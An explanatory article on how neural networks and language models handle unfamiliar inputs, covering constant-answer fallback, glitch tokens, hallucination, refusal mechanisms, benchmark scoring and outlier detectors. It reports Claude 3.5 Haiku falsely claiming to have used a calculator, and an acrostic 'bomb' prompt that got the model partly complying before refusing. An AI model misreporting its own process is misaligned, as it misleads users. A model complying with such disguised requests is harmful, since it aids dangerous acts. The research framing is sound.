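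The next layer receives these smaller numbers and may shrink them again. If three layers each cut an outlier's signal to a third of its strength relative to an ordinary input's, about 4% of that strength remains. The biases don't shrink, so they largely determine the output.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. As the rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay in the weights' main directions, and the values in the later layers shrank. They also calculated the networks' output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases from there on, and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution. They found similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

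The biases may come to hold the average answer partly because networks learn it first. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so every training example helps to adjust it, whereas a feature of cats matters only for some examples. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved that in certain networks without ReLUs or other nonlinear units, the output moves towards the average answer before it starts to differ between inputs. Convolutional networks went through the same early phase on digits and CIFAR-10, and so did people who spent three days learning a similar task. Features that all the training inputs share can have the same effect even without biases. These results concern the start of training, though, and later training could in principle have moved the average answer out of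 the biases. The evidence that it stays there comes from the calculation with zero features.

Kang and colleagues also proved part of the mechanism for simplified ReLU networks with two labels, assuming inputs of limited size and training in infinitely small steps. If such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer ends up responding almost only to a single direction, and features outside that direction produce a small output. The measurements support the hypothesis that an outlier's features lie outside that direction, but the proof does not establish it. They showed that if the last layer has a bias, its value depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the two classes. The bias therefore matches the constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

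### Inputs that make the features larger

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which the predictions moved away from the constant. In the first, an adversary had altered the digits. The altered digits were easier to distinguish from the training data than ordinary digits were, but their features were larger in every layer, perhaps because the alterations push the features towards the directions the weights respond to.

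The second was faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Blurring had moved the age estimates towards the average, but impulse noise made the features larger and raised the estimates. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they are not certain.

Both cases help reconcile the drift towards a constant with the theorem that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from the data. In a simple example, the last layer has two features, and the two labels are equally common. The gap between the logits is twice the first feature, and the second feature doesn't affect it.

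| Input | Features | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | (2, 0) | 4 | 98% |
| Outlier that leaves the learned direction | (0.2, 2) | 0.4 | 60% |
| Outlier that goes further along it | (6, 0) | 12 | 99.999% |
| The 60% outlier with its features multiplied by ten | (2, 20) | 4 | 98% |

Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs like the 60% outlier, and the altered digits resemble the one at 99.999%. The last row shows why the theorem still holds. An unfamiliar input usually keeps a small component along the learned direction, and scaling up the input scales up that component too. Some sensor readings can be scaled up without limit, but photographs cannot.

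Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises when an input is scaled up without limit, and Kang and colleagues found that features shrank in most of their tests and grew in the rest. A natural inference is that both results depend on how much of the input lies along the learned directions, but neither group tracked one network through both kinds of change.

Ziomek and colleagues connect the two results in another way, by analyzing very wide networks. With many input dimensions, the kernel of a wide ReLU network barely varies until the inputs become fairly large, and most inputs smaller than that are already unfamiliar. Predictions for these smaller inputs would be nearly constant, and any growth would begin only with larger ones. The researchers' proof of unlimited growth also requires all the training inputs to point in broadly similar directions, which they say rarely happens in many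 dimensions. This last argument seems weaker for raw images. Pixel values are never negative, so raw images point in broadly similar directions unless developers first subtract the average brightness.

### Making abstention the default

Kang and colleagues used the drift towards the constant to make a model abstain. In their task, a right answer earned a reward of +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. The network learned to predict the reward for each possible action rather than label probabilities, and the system took the action with the highest predicted reward. For CIFAR-10, the network had eleven outputs, one for each label and one for abstaining.

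Under squared error, the constant is the average reward of each action. Any one of the ten labels is right for a tenth of the training pictures, so choosing it without looking at the picture earns on average

$$0.1\times(+1) + 0.9\times(-4) = -3.5$$

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that falls back completely on the constant abstains. A partial fallback can be enough. For a familiar car, the network predicts a reward close to +1 for "car" and −4 for the other labels. As the input becomes stranger, all of these predictions move towards −3.5. If the prediction for "car" moves in a straight line, it falls below 0 after only 22% of the way, and abstaining becomes the best action.

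As Kang and colleagues added more noise to pictures of cars, the reward-predicting system abstained more often. They compared it with a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, the furniture pictures and the two collections with unfamiliar subtypes. Both earned similar rewards on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the reward-predicting system abstained more often and earned considerably higher rewards, while the classifier almost never abstained. The best action in the classifier's training data was always to name the right label, so the constant output it fell back on was a mix of labels with no weight on abstaining.

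A third system in the comparison was a classifier that abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold. It did better still, but its developers had given it the reward rule and adjusted its confidence using the unfamiliar test data, which developers would not have in advance. Kang and colleagues treated it as an upper limit. The comparison shows that the fallback answer depends on the outputs and rewards that developers choose before training. A developer who wants the network to fall back on abstaining has to make it one of the options, with a reward that makes it the best choice when the input gives no information. The comparison does not show that predicting rewards would beat a classifier with a threshold set on ordinary data, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that it is the best way to abstain.

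That also depends on the mix of labels. If 90% of the training pictures were cats, always answering "cat" would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average. The network would then fall back on "cat", even with the same penalty for mistakes and option to abstain. Under these rewards, abstaining is the default only if no label accounts for more than 80% of the training data.

A regression model trained with squared error cannot abstain, and it can be hard to notice when it falls back on the average answer. If it estimates an age of 40 for a face too blurred to recognise, the estimate looks like any other. A model that predicts a Gaussian may return the same 40, but if it has fallen back on its constant answer, it also returns a larger standard deviation, which a detector can use as an outlier score.

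## How language models answer unfamiliar questions

An image of an aeroplane is clearly outside the training data of a cat-dog classifier. It is harder to tell what is outside a language model's training data, because developers train the model on a large part of the internet. The question "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" uses common words in a common order, but the training data may contain nothing about anyone with that name. Outsiders can rarely check, because few developers publish their training data.

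Language models are also trained in two stages, and an input can be unlike the data used in either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of requests and suitable responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, write that models tend to give plausible but false answers to questions outside the pretraining data and nonsensical answers to questions outside the fine-tuning data. To measure how unfamiliar a question is, they show the pretrained model a few solved examples and then the question. The worse the model does, the more unfamiliar they consider the question. This method requires the correct answer, so it works in research but not in a system that has to decide how to route a question before anyone knows the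 answer.

A language model can encounter three kinds of outlier: a string of text that rarely appeared in its training data, a task it was never trained on, and a question about a fact that was rare or absent in that data.

### Tokens with almost no training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens that often occur together in a sample, until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

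The sample used to build a tokenizer is usually smaller than the model's training data and may come from elsewhere, so a string can get its own token and then hardly appear in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code models, to single documents. One demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be, and another was a word list for a Wordle game that included Swiss German.

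A token's input vector changes mainly when the token occurs in the training text. If the token never occurs, the vector stays near its small initial values, or shrinks if the developers apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training. Either way, the vector carries almost no information about what the string means. Many models also have a separate output vector for each token, which they use to compute its logit as a possible next token. Training keeps lowering the logits of tokens that are never the right answer, so their output vectors all move in a similar direction.

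Land and Bartolo used both effects to find under-trained tokens, often called glitch tokens. They looked for tokens with short input vectors or, in models that use the same vectors for input and output, tokens whose vectors pointed in the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that make a model repeat a string, and confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1% every time. On OLMo, a model with public training data, this method found 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested almost the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

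Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The number depended a good deal on where the tokenizer came from. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed cases. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 200, including the " SolidGoldMagikarp" of the paper's title.

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek models, when asked to repeat the token " Nameeee", variously mistook it for an emoji or a mathematical expression. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens Land and Bartolo tried, and some could not then distinguish the original string from their own incorrect version.

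Newer models still have the problem, though estimates of its size depend heavily on the test. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as faulty if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its letters. By that standard, 11.9% of the tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and 17.2% of those in Llama 3.1 8B are faulty. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 0.4% in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3.1 8B. Most of that gap probably reflects the wider definition in *GlitchPatch*, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles well. *GlitchPatch* also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but its experiments cover ten models with public weights.

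*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B using only the model's weights. They include Chinese lottery spam and reserved entries that stand for no text. This result is preliminary, and the cutoff of two standard deviations below the average score would flag about 2% of any bell-shaped set of scores, even if all the tokens were healthy.

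In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, described a game about building forts. Asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons, so it had learned the information but did not retrieve it from the single token. Their repair replaces each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string. It fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average without changing the model. Deleting the rule that forms a faulty token worked less well, because longer words may need that rule. For example, without the fragment "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure" as one token, and the model then failed on "Infrastructure" too.

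### Tasks the model has not practised

Tokens also make some simple tasks hard. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so to count the letters it has to know how each piece is spelled. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, listed the letters one by one and reliably reached the right answer, 1.

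An unusual request is easy to confuse with a difficult one. Kalai and colleagues accept that prompts unlike the training data often cause errors, but they think the model's limitations matter more in this case because R1 can do the same task. This argument depends on the two models having had similar training data.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published by Anthropic in its Transformer Circuits Thread, examines two related failures in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It breaks the model's internal activity into components that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traces which of them contributed to each word of an answer. One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. The model had no calculator, but its answer included a claim to have used one. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation, though they do not rule one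 out, because their method is incomplete.

The other prompt asked the model to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make the thing they spelled. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses direct requests of this kind, but here it wrote the word, began to comply and refused only in the next sentence. The trace suggests that the model produced the letters in separate steps and never combined them into a request for a bomb. The components for harmful requests became strongly active only after the answer contained the words "to make a bomb". Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether similar prompts were in the training data, but the case shows how a model can handle each instruction separately and miss their combined meaning.

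### Why a base model guesses at rare facts

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was used like a base model to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered "pickleball". In ordinary text, the name of a sport usually follows those words, so a guess is a good prediction even though it is probably false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

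Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model must generate false statements. They argue that a model that generated only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which ones it assigns a high probability. Generating only true statements is therefore at least as hard as sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can correctly sort true birthdays from false ones without having seen the true ones.

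The number of facts that occur only once in the training data shows how many are missing. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned belong to people whose birthday occurs only once, then roughly 20% of future birthday questions will concern people who do not occur at all. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

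$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the data. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples, sr = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%.

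The bound does not rule out a model that always answers "I don't know", but only because such a model would have a large δ. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which pushes δ towards zero. The result therefore explains why base models guess, but it doesn't settle whether later training can stop them from guessing.

### Familiar names and the decision to decline

After fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined the question about Batkin. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what separates declining from answering in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

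They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Across all four types, some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the components for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men". These components also responded as expected to most of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

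To test whether the components affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's internal vector x while it was processing the question:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The vector d is the component's direction and α is the strength of the push. The test used 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

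The model's attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, partly explain this. Some of them retrieve facts about a name, and these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less even to names the model knew. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their directions also changed the fine-tuned model's refusals, so fine-tuning seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

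According to the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" components that appear to be active by default for any question a user asks, and components for familiar names and topics suppress them. Michael Jordan's name triggers this suppression, so the model answers "Basketball", but Batkin's name does not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those components for Jordan, it sometimes gave one-word answers such as "Underspecified".

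This mechanism can fail when a subject is only partly familiar to the model. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" components, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. The familiar name seems to have been enough to trigger an answer, even without the relevant fact. This suggests that an obscure question about a well-known person may be riskier than any question about an unknown one, although one example can't show how often that happens.

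The interventions only partly explain the model's behavior. Activating the "unknown name" components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interesting effects required raising the components' activity well above normal. Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, with vectors about twice as long as the model's own. Such interventions can show that a component can change an answer, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

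### How fine-tuning sets the default

Katie Kang, who led the research on networks that drift towards an average answer, found something similar in language models. She and her colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the constant response that best fits the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, rather than the whole training set. During fine-tuning, the model can learn to answer familiar examples from what it already knows, but it lacks the knowledge to answer unfamiliar ones, so it learns what kind of response they usually get.

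In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. As new questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the model trained on the second drifted towards B and C.

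Developers can use the same effect to make a model decline to answer. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar trivia questions in a model's training data "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not matched to the unfamiliar questions, and it declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions at the same rate. Good labels therefore depend on which questions are unfamiliar to a particular model, and a model trained on more text would need new ones.

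Rewards had a similar effect, as they did in the image networks that learned to abstain. Two models received +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random choice among four options scored −1.75 on average. Declining also scored −3 for one model, which made guessing the better choice, but it scored 0 for the other, which made declining better. As the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more often and the second declined more often. The experiment used Llama 2, an old model, but it isolates the effect of the reward, which comparisons between commercial models cannot do.

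### What a guess is worth in a test

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare language models reward guessing too. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns 0. On 1,000 birthday questions, a model that knows none of the dates would average about 2.7 points by guessing, but it would also make about 997 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining.

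They propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows the average score for answering, while declining always earns 0. (For a target of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

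| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 50% (penalty 1) | Target 75% (penalty 3) | Target 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks. They think a separate test for hallucination would do little as long as guessing raises a model's score everywhere else.

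*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that scoring encourages guessing but adds another cause. Developers often fine-tune models on human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not change that preference. The paper also argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination regardless of incentives. Kalai and colleagues reject claims that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic and return "I don't know" to everything else. The example is correct, but that program would not be useful as a general assistant, so it shows little about how many right answers a useful model would have to give up to avoid hallucinating.

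The rule also helps only if the model can estimate p. Kalai and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time, but further training can worsen their calibration. Ferrando and colleagues found a component in a small Gemma model whose activity indicated uncertainty before the answer began. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but far from reliable. It is also unclear whether better scoring would have prevented the Karpathy error, which seems to stem from what the model recognised.

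### How often current models answer wrongly instead of declining

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right:

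$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. If the net score is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, as its description implies, the remaining figures can be calculated.

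| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 10 | about 37 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

When they did not have the right answer, Fable usually gave a wrong one, while Carbon usually declined or answered in part. Fable scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half the credit for a right answer. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Carbon about 17 points and Fable −130. Kalai and colleagues would expect this reversal from a change in scoring. But both companies compete on much the same tests, so the wide gap between their models also suggests that benchmark incentives leave developers considerable freedom.

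In the April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. These results are not directly comparable with the October figures because the new edition dropped questions that had become too easy.

A low hallucination rate also does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

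## How detectors score an input

Detectors differ mainly in what they compute the outlier score from. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors that work on a trained image classifier without retraining it. Seven use only the classifier's outputs, four use its features and seven combine the two. The other three use earlier layers or gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Some other detectors need extra models or a different kind of training.

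The example with two bell curves, centred on +1 and −1, shows how much the choice of score matters. A classifier whose logits are x for class A and −x for class B gives the exact class probabilities. A useful detector should give a higher outlier score to x = 10, which is nine standard deviations from the nearest centre, than to x = 1, which is the centre of A.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

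Three common scores use only the logits $z_k$ or the probabilities $p_k$:

$$s_{\text{conf}}=1-\max_k p_k \qquad s_{\text{logit}}=-\max_k z_k \qquad s_{\text{energy}}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

They cost almost nothing to run, because the classifier computes the logits anyway.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the confidence score as a baseline. It relies on classifiers spreading probability more evenly across classes for outliers than for ordinary inputs, and it works with any softmax classifier, including text classifiers. They tested it on a model trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The score separated the articles from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

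Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. The largest logit also depends on their overall level, so it helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they produce small features and therefore small logits.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) presents the energy score, which combines all the logits. It is close to the maximum-logit score, differing by at most log 10 (about 2.3) when there are ten labels. Lower energy means a more ordinary input. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally confident on a CIFAR-10 photograph (100%) and a house number (99%), but the energy score separated them clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11. Averaged over six collections of outliers, replacing confidence with energy reduced FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, though AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

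All three scores wrongly make x = 10 look more ordinary than x = 1. Between x = 1 and x = 10, the confidence score falls from 0.12 to 0.000000002, the largest logit rises from 1 to 10, and the energy falls from −1.13 to −10.

This is awkward for the theory behind the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how thickly ordinary inputs are spread around a point. They start from a formula that turns any set of energies into a density:

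$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here E is the energy and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Ordinary training does not force this density to match that of the real inputs, because adding the same amount to both logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. For example, the logits $-(x-1)^2/2$ and $-(x+1)^2/2$ give the same probabilities as x and −x at every point, so both pairs fit the labels equally well. With the first pair, the energy is −0.13 at x = 1 and 40.5 at x = 10, so the detector would easily flag x = 10.

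Liu and colleagues also point out that training raises the logit of the correct label, which tends to lower the energy of training examples. This plausibly explains why the score often works on photographs, but it does not guarantee that inputs outside the training data will have higher energy.

### Distances to the training examples

A distance score compares the input's features with those of the training examples. For the Mahalanobis score, developers run the training examples through the finished network and calculate the average features of each class, $\mu_k$, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. The score of an input with features h is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

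$$s(x)=\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix gives a departure more weight in directions where the training examples vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1, a departure of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second. In the bell-curve example, where the only feature is x, the distance is 0 at x = 1 and nine standard deviations at x = 10, so this score flags the outlier.

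The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes this as assuming that the features come from a mixture of Gaussians. If indoor and outdoor photographs of cats in the training data formed two separate clouds, their average could lie in the empty space between them. An outlier at that average would get a score of 0.

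The k-nearest-neighbour score does not need this assumption. It is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example:

$$s(x)=\lVert h-h_{(k)}\rVert$$

A detector can score an input by its distance to the kth-nearest training example. If no training value exceeds 6 and many lie near 1, the score is at least 4 at x = 10 and close to 0 at x = 1. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a stray training example.

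A detector that compares an input with individual training examples has to store the features of every example it might use. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and ResNet-50, a widely used image network, computes 2,048 features for each. Storing them all takes about 10 gigabytes of memory. A detector that stores only the class averages and one covariance matrix shared by all classes needs about 25 megabytes.

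Both scores depend on what information the network keeps in its features. Suppose each input in the bell-curve example has a second number, which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. This number does not help tell A from B, so a classifier can ignore it and use only the first number as its feature. The second number in the input (1, 100) is 100 standard deviations from its mean, but the input's distance in feature space is 0, so the detector does not flag it.

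An earlier layer may contain information that the last layers discard. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained diagnostic networks on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations and tested them on scans that had annotations. In one network, the Mahalanobis distance in an early layer detected the annotated scans with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.56 for confidence. But distance separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.66 for confidence. An unusual scan may still be easy to diagnose. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores together.

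Some detectors change the features before computing an output score. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large features and then usually computes the energy. This targets outliers that make the features larger. Clipping x at 3 would raise the energy of x = 10 from −10 to −3. This is an improvement, but the energy is still lower than the −1.13 at x = 1.

### Disagreement among several models

Models trained separately on the same examples should agree where the data determine the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. A common measure of disagreement among M models is

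$$s(x)=H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p^{(m)}\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

where $p^{(m)}$ is the list of probabilities from model m, and H is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. The formula subtracts the average doubt within each model from the doubt in their combined answer.

A score that measures how much models disagree can separate a photograph of a cat and a dog on a sofa from one of an aeroplane, even if the average answer for both is 50% cat and 50% dog. If two models each give the sofa photograph 50% for both labels, the score is 0. If one model gives the aeroplane 99% for cat and the other gives it 99% for dog, the score is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels.

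Measuring disagreement between models fails when they all make the same mistake. Three logistic regressions with weights of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 give class A probabilities of 86%, 88% and 90% at x = 1. At x = 10, all three give A a probability of almost 100%, so the disagreement falls from 0.0014 to almost 0. They would also agree on the input (1, 100) if none of them used the second number.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training but runs one network many times on each input. Anthony and Kamnitsas used 100 runs per input.

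### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the input density p(x) and does not need labels. Its outlier score is usually −log p(x), and this relies on outliers falling where the density is low. The method requires a second model, which may take at least as much computation as the classifier.

One type, the normalising flow, uses a reversible function f to turn each image into a list of numbers that should follow simple bell curves. It then calculates

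$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the transformed image under those bell curves. The second term corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around the image.

In the bell-curve example, the exact density is available without any training. The table compares the outlier scores of one ordinary input and two outliers, which should get higher scores.

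| Outlier score | Ordinary (1, 0) | Outlier (10, 0) | Outlier (1, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − confidence | 0.12 | 0.000000002 | 0.12 |
| Minus the largest logit | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Energy | −1.13 | −10.00 | −1.13 |
| Disagreement of three models | 0.0014 | almost 0 | 0.0014 |
| Distance to the nearest class average, in standard deviations | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| −log density of both numbers | 2.4 | 43 | 5,002 |

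Only the density catches both outliers, because it covers both numbers and is exactly right. But a generative model for photographs has to estimate its density from examples, and that estimate can be badly misleading.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested it on images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the total gap is about 3,300 bits, which means an average house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of an average new photograph.

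PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on, as Glow had. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothing. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than house numbers.

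"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" first considers the stretching term in Glow's density formula as a possible cause, because it accounted for most of the difference in scores between the two datasets. But a version of Glow in which that term was the same for every image still gave higher density to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. For this version, the paper explains the gap by the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. A collection of less varied images can lie near the centre of a more varied one, where the density is high.

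### Why the most likely input can be an outlier

A very high likelihood can be a sign that an input is unusual. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the coin lands heads exactly 90 times in 13% of attempts. It lands heads all 100 times in only about one attempt in 38,000.

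In information theory, the typical set is the set of sequences whose log-likelihood is close to the average. It includes nearly all observed sequences but may not include the most likely one.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this explanation for the house numbers. They illustrated it with a bell curve over images, centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but a random draw almost never looks like it, because each of the many pixels varies a little. If an image has 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre.

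Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a single input, it calculates

$$s(x)=\left|-\log p(x)-\hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of −log p(x) over the training examples. For the coin, this average is 32.5 and the value for 100 heads is 10.5, so that sequence gets a score of 22. For a batch of inputs, the test first averages −log p(x) over the batch.

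The test cannot detect outliers whose likelihood is normal. For example, 90 heads followed by 10 tails gets the same score as any other ordering of the same flips, even though the order looks suspicious. On images, the test caught the outliers in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

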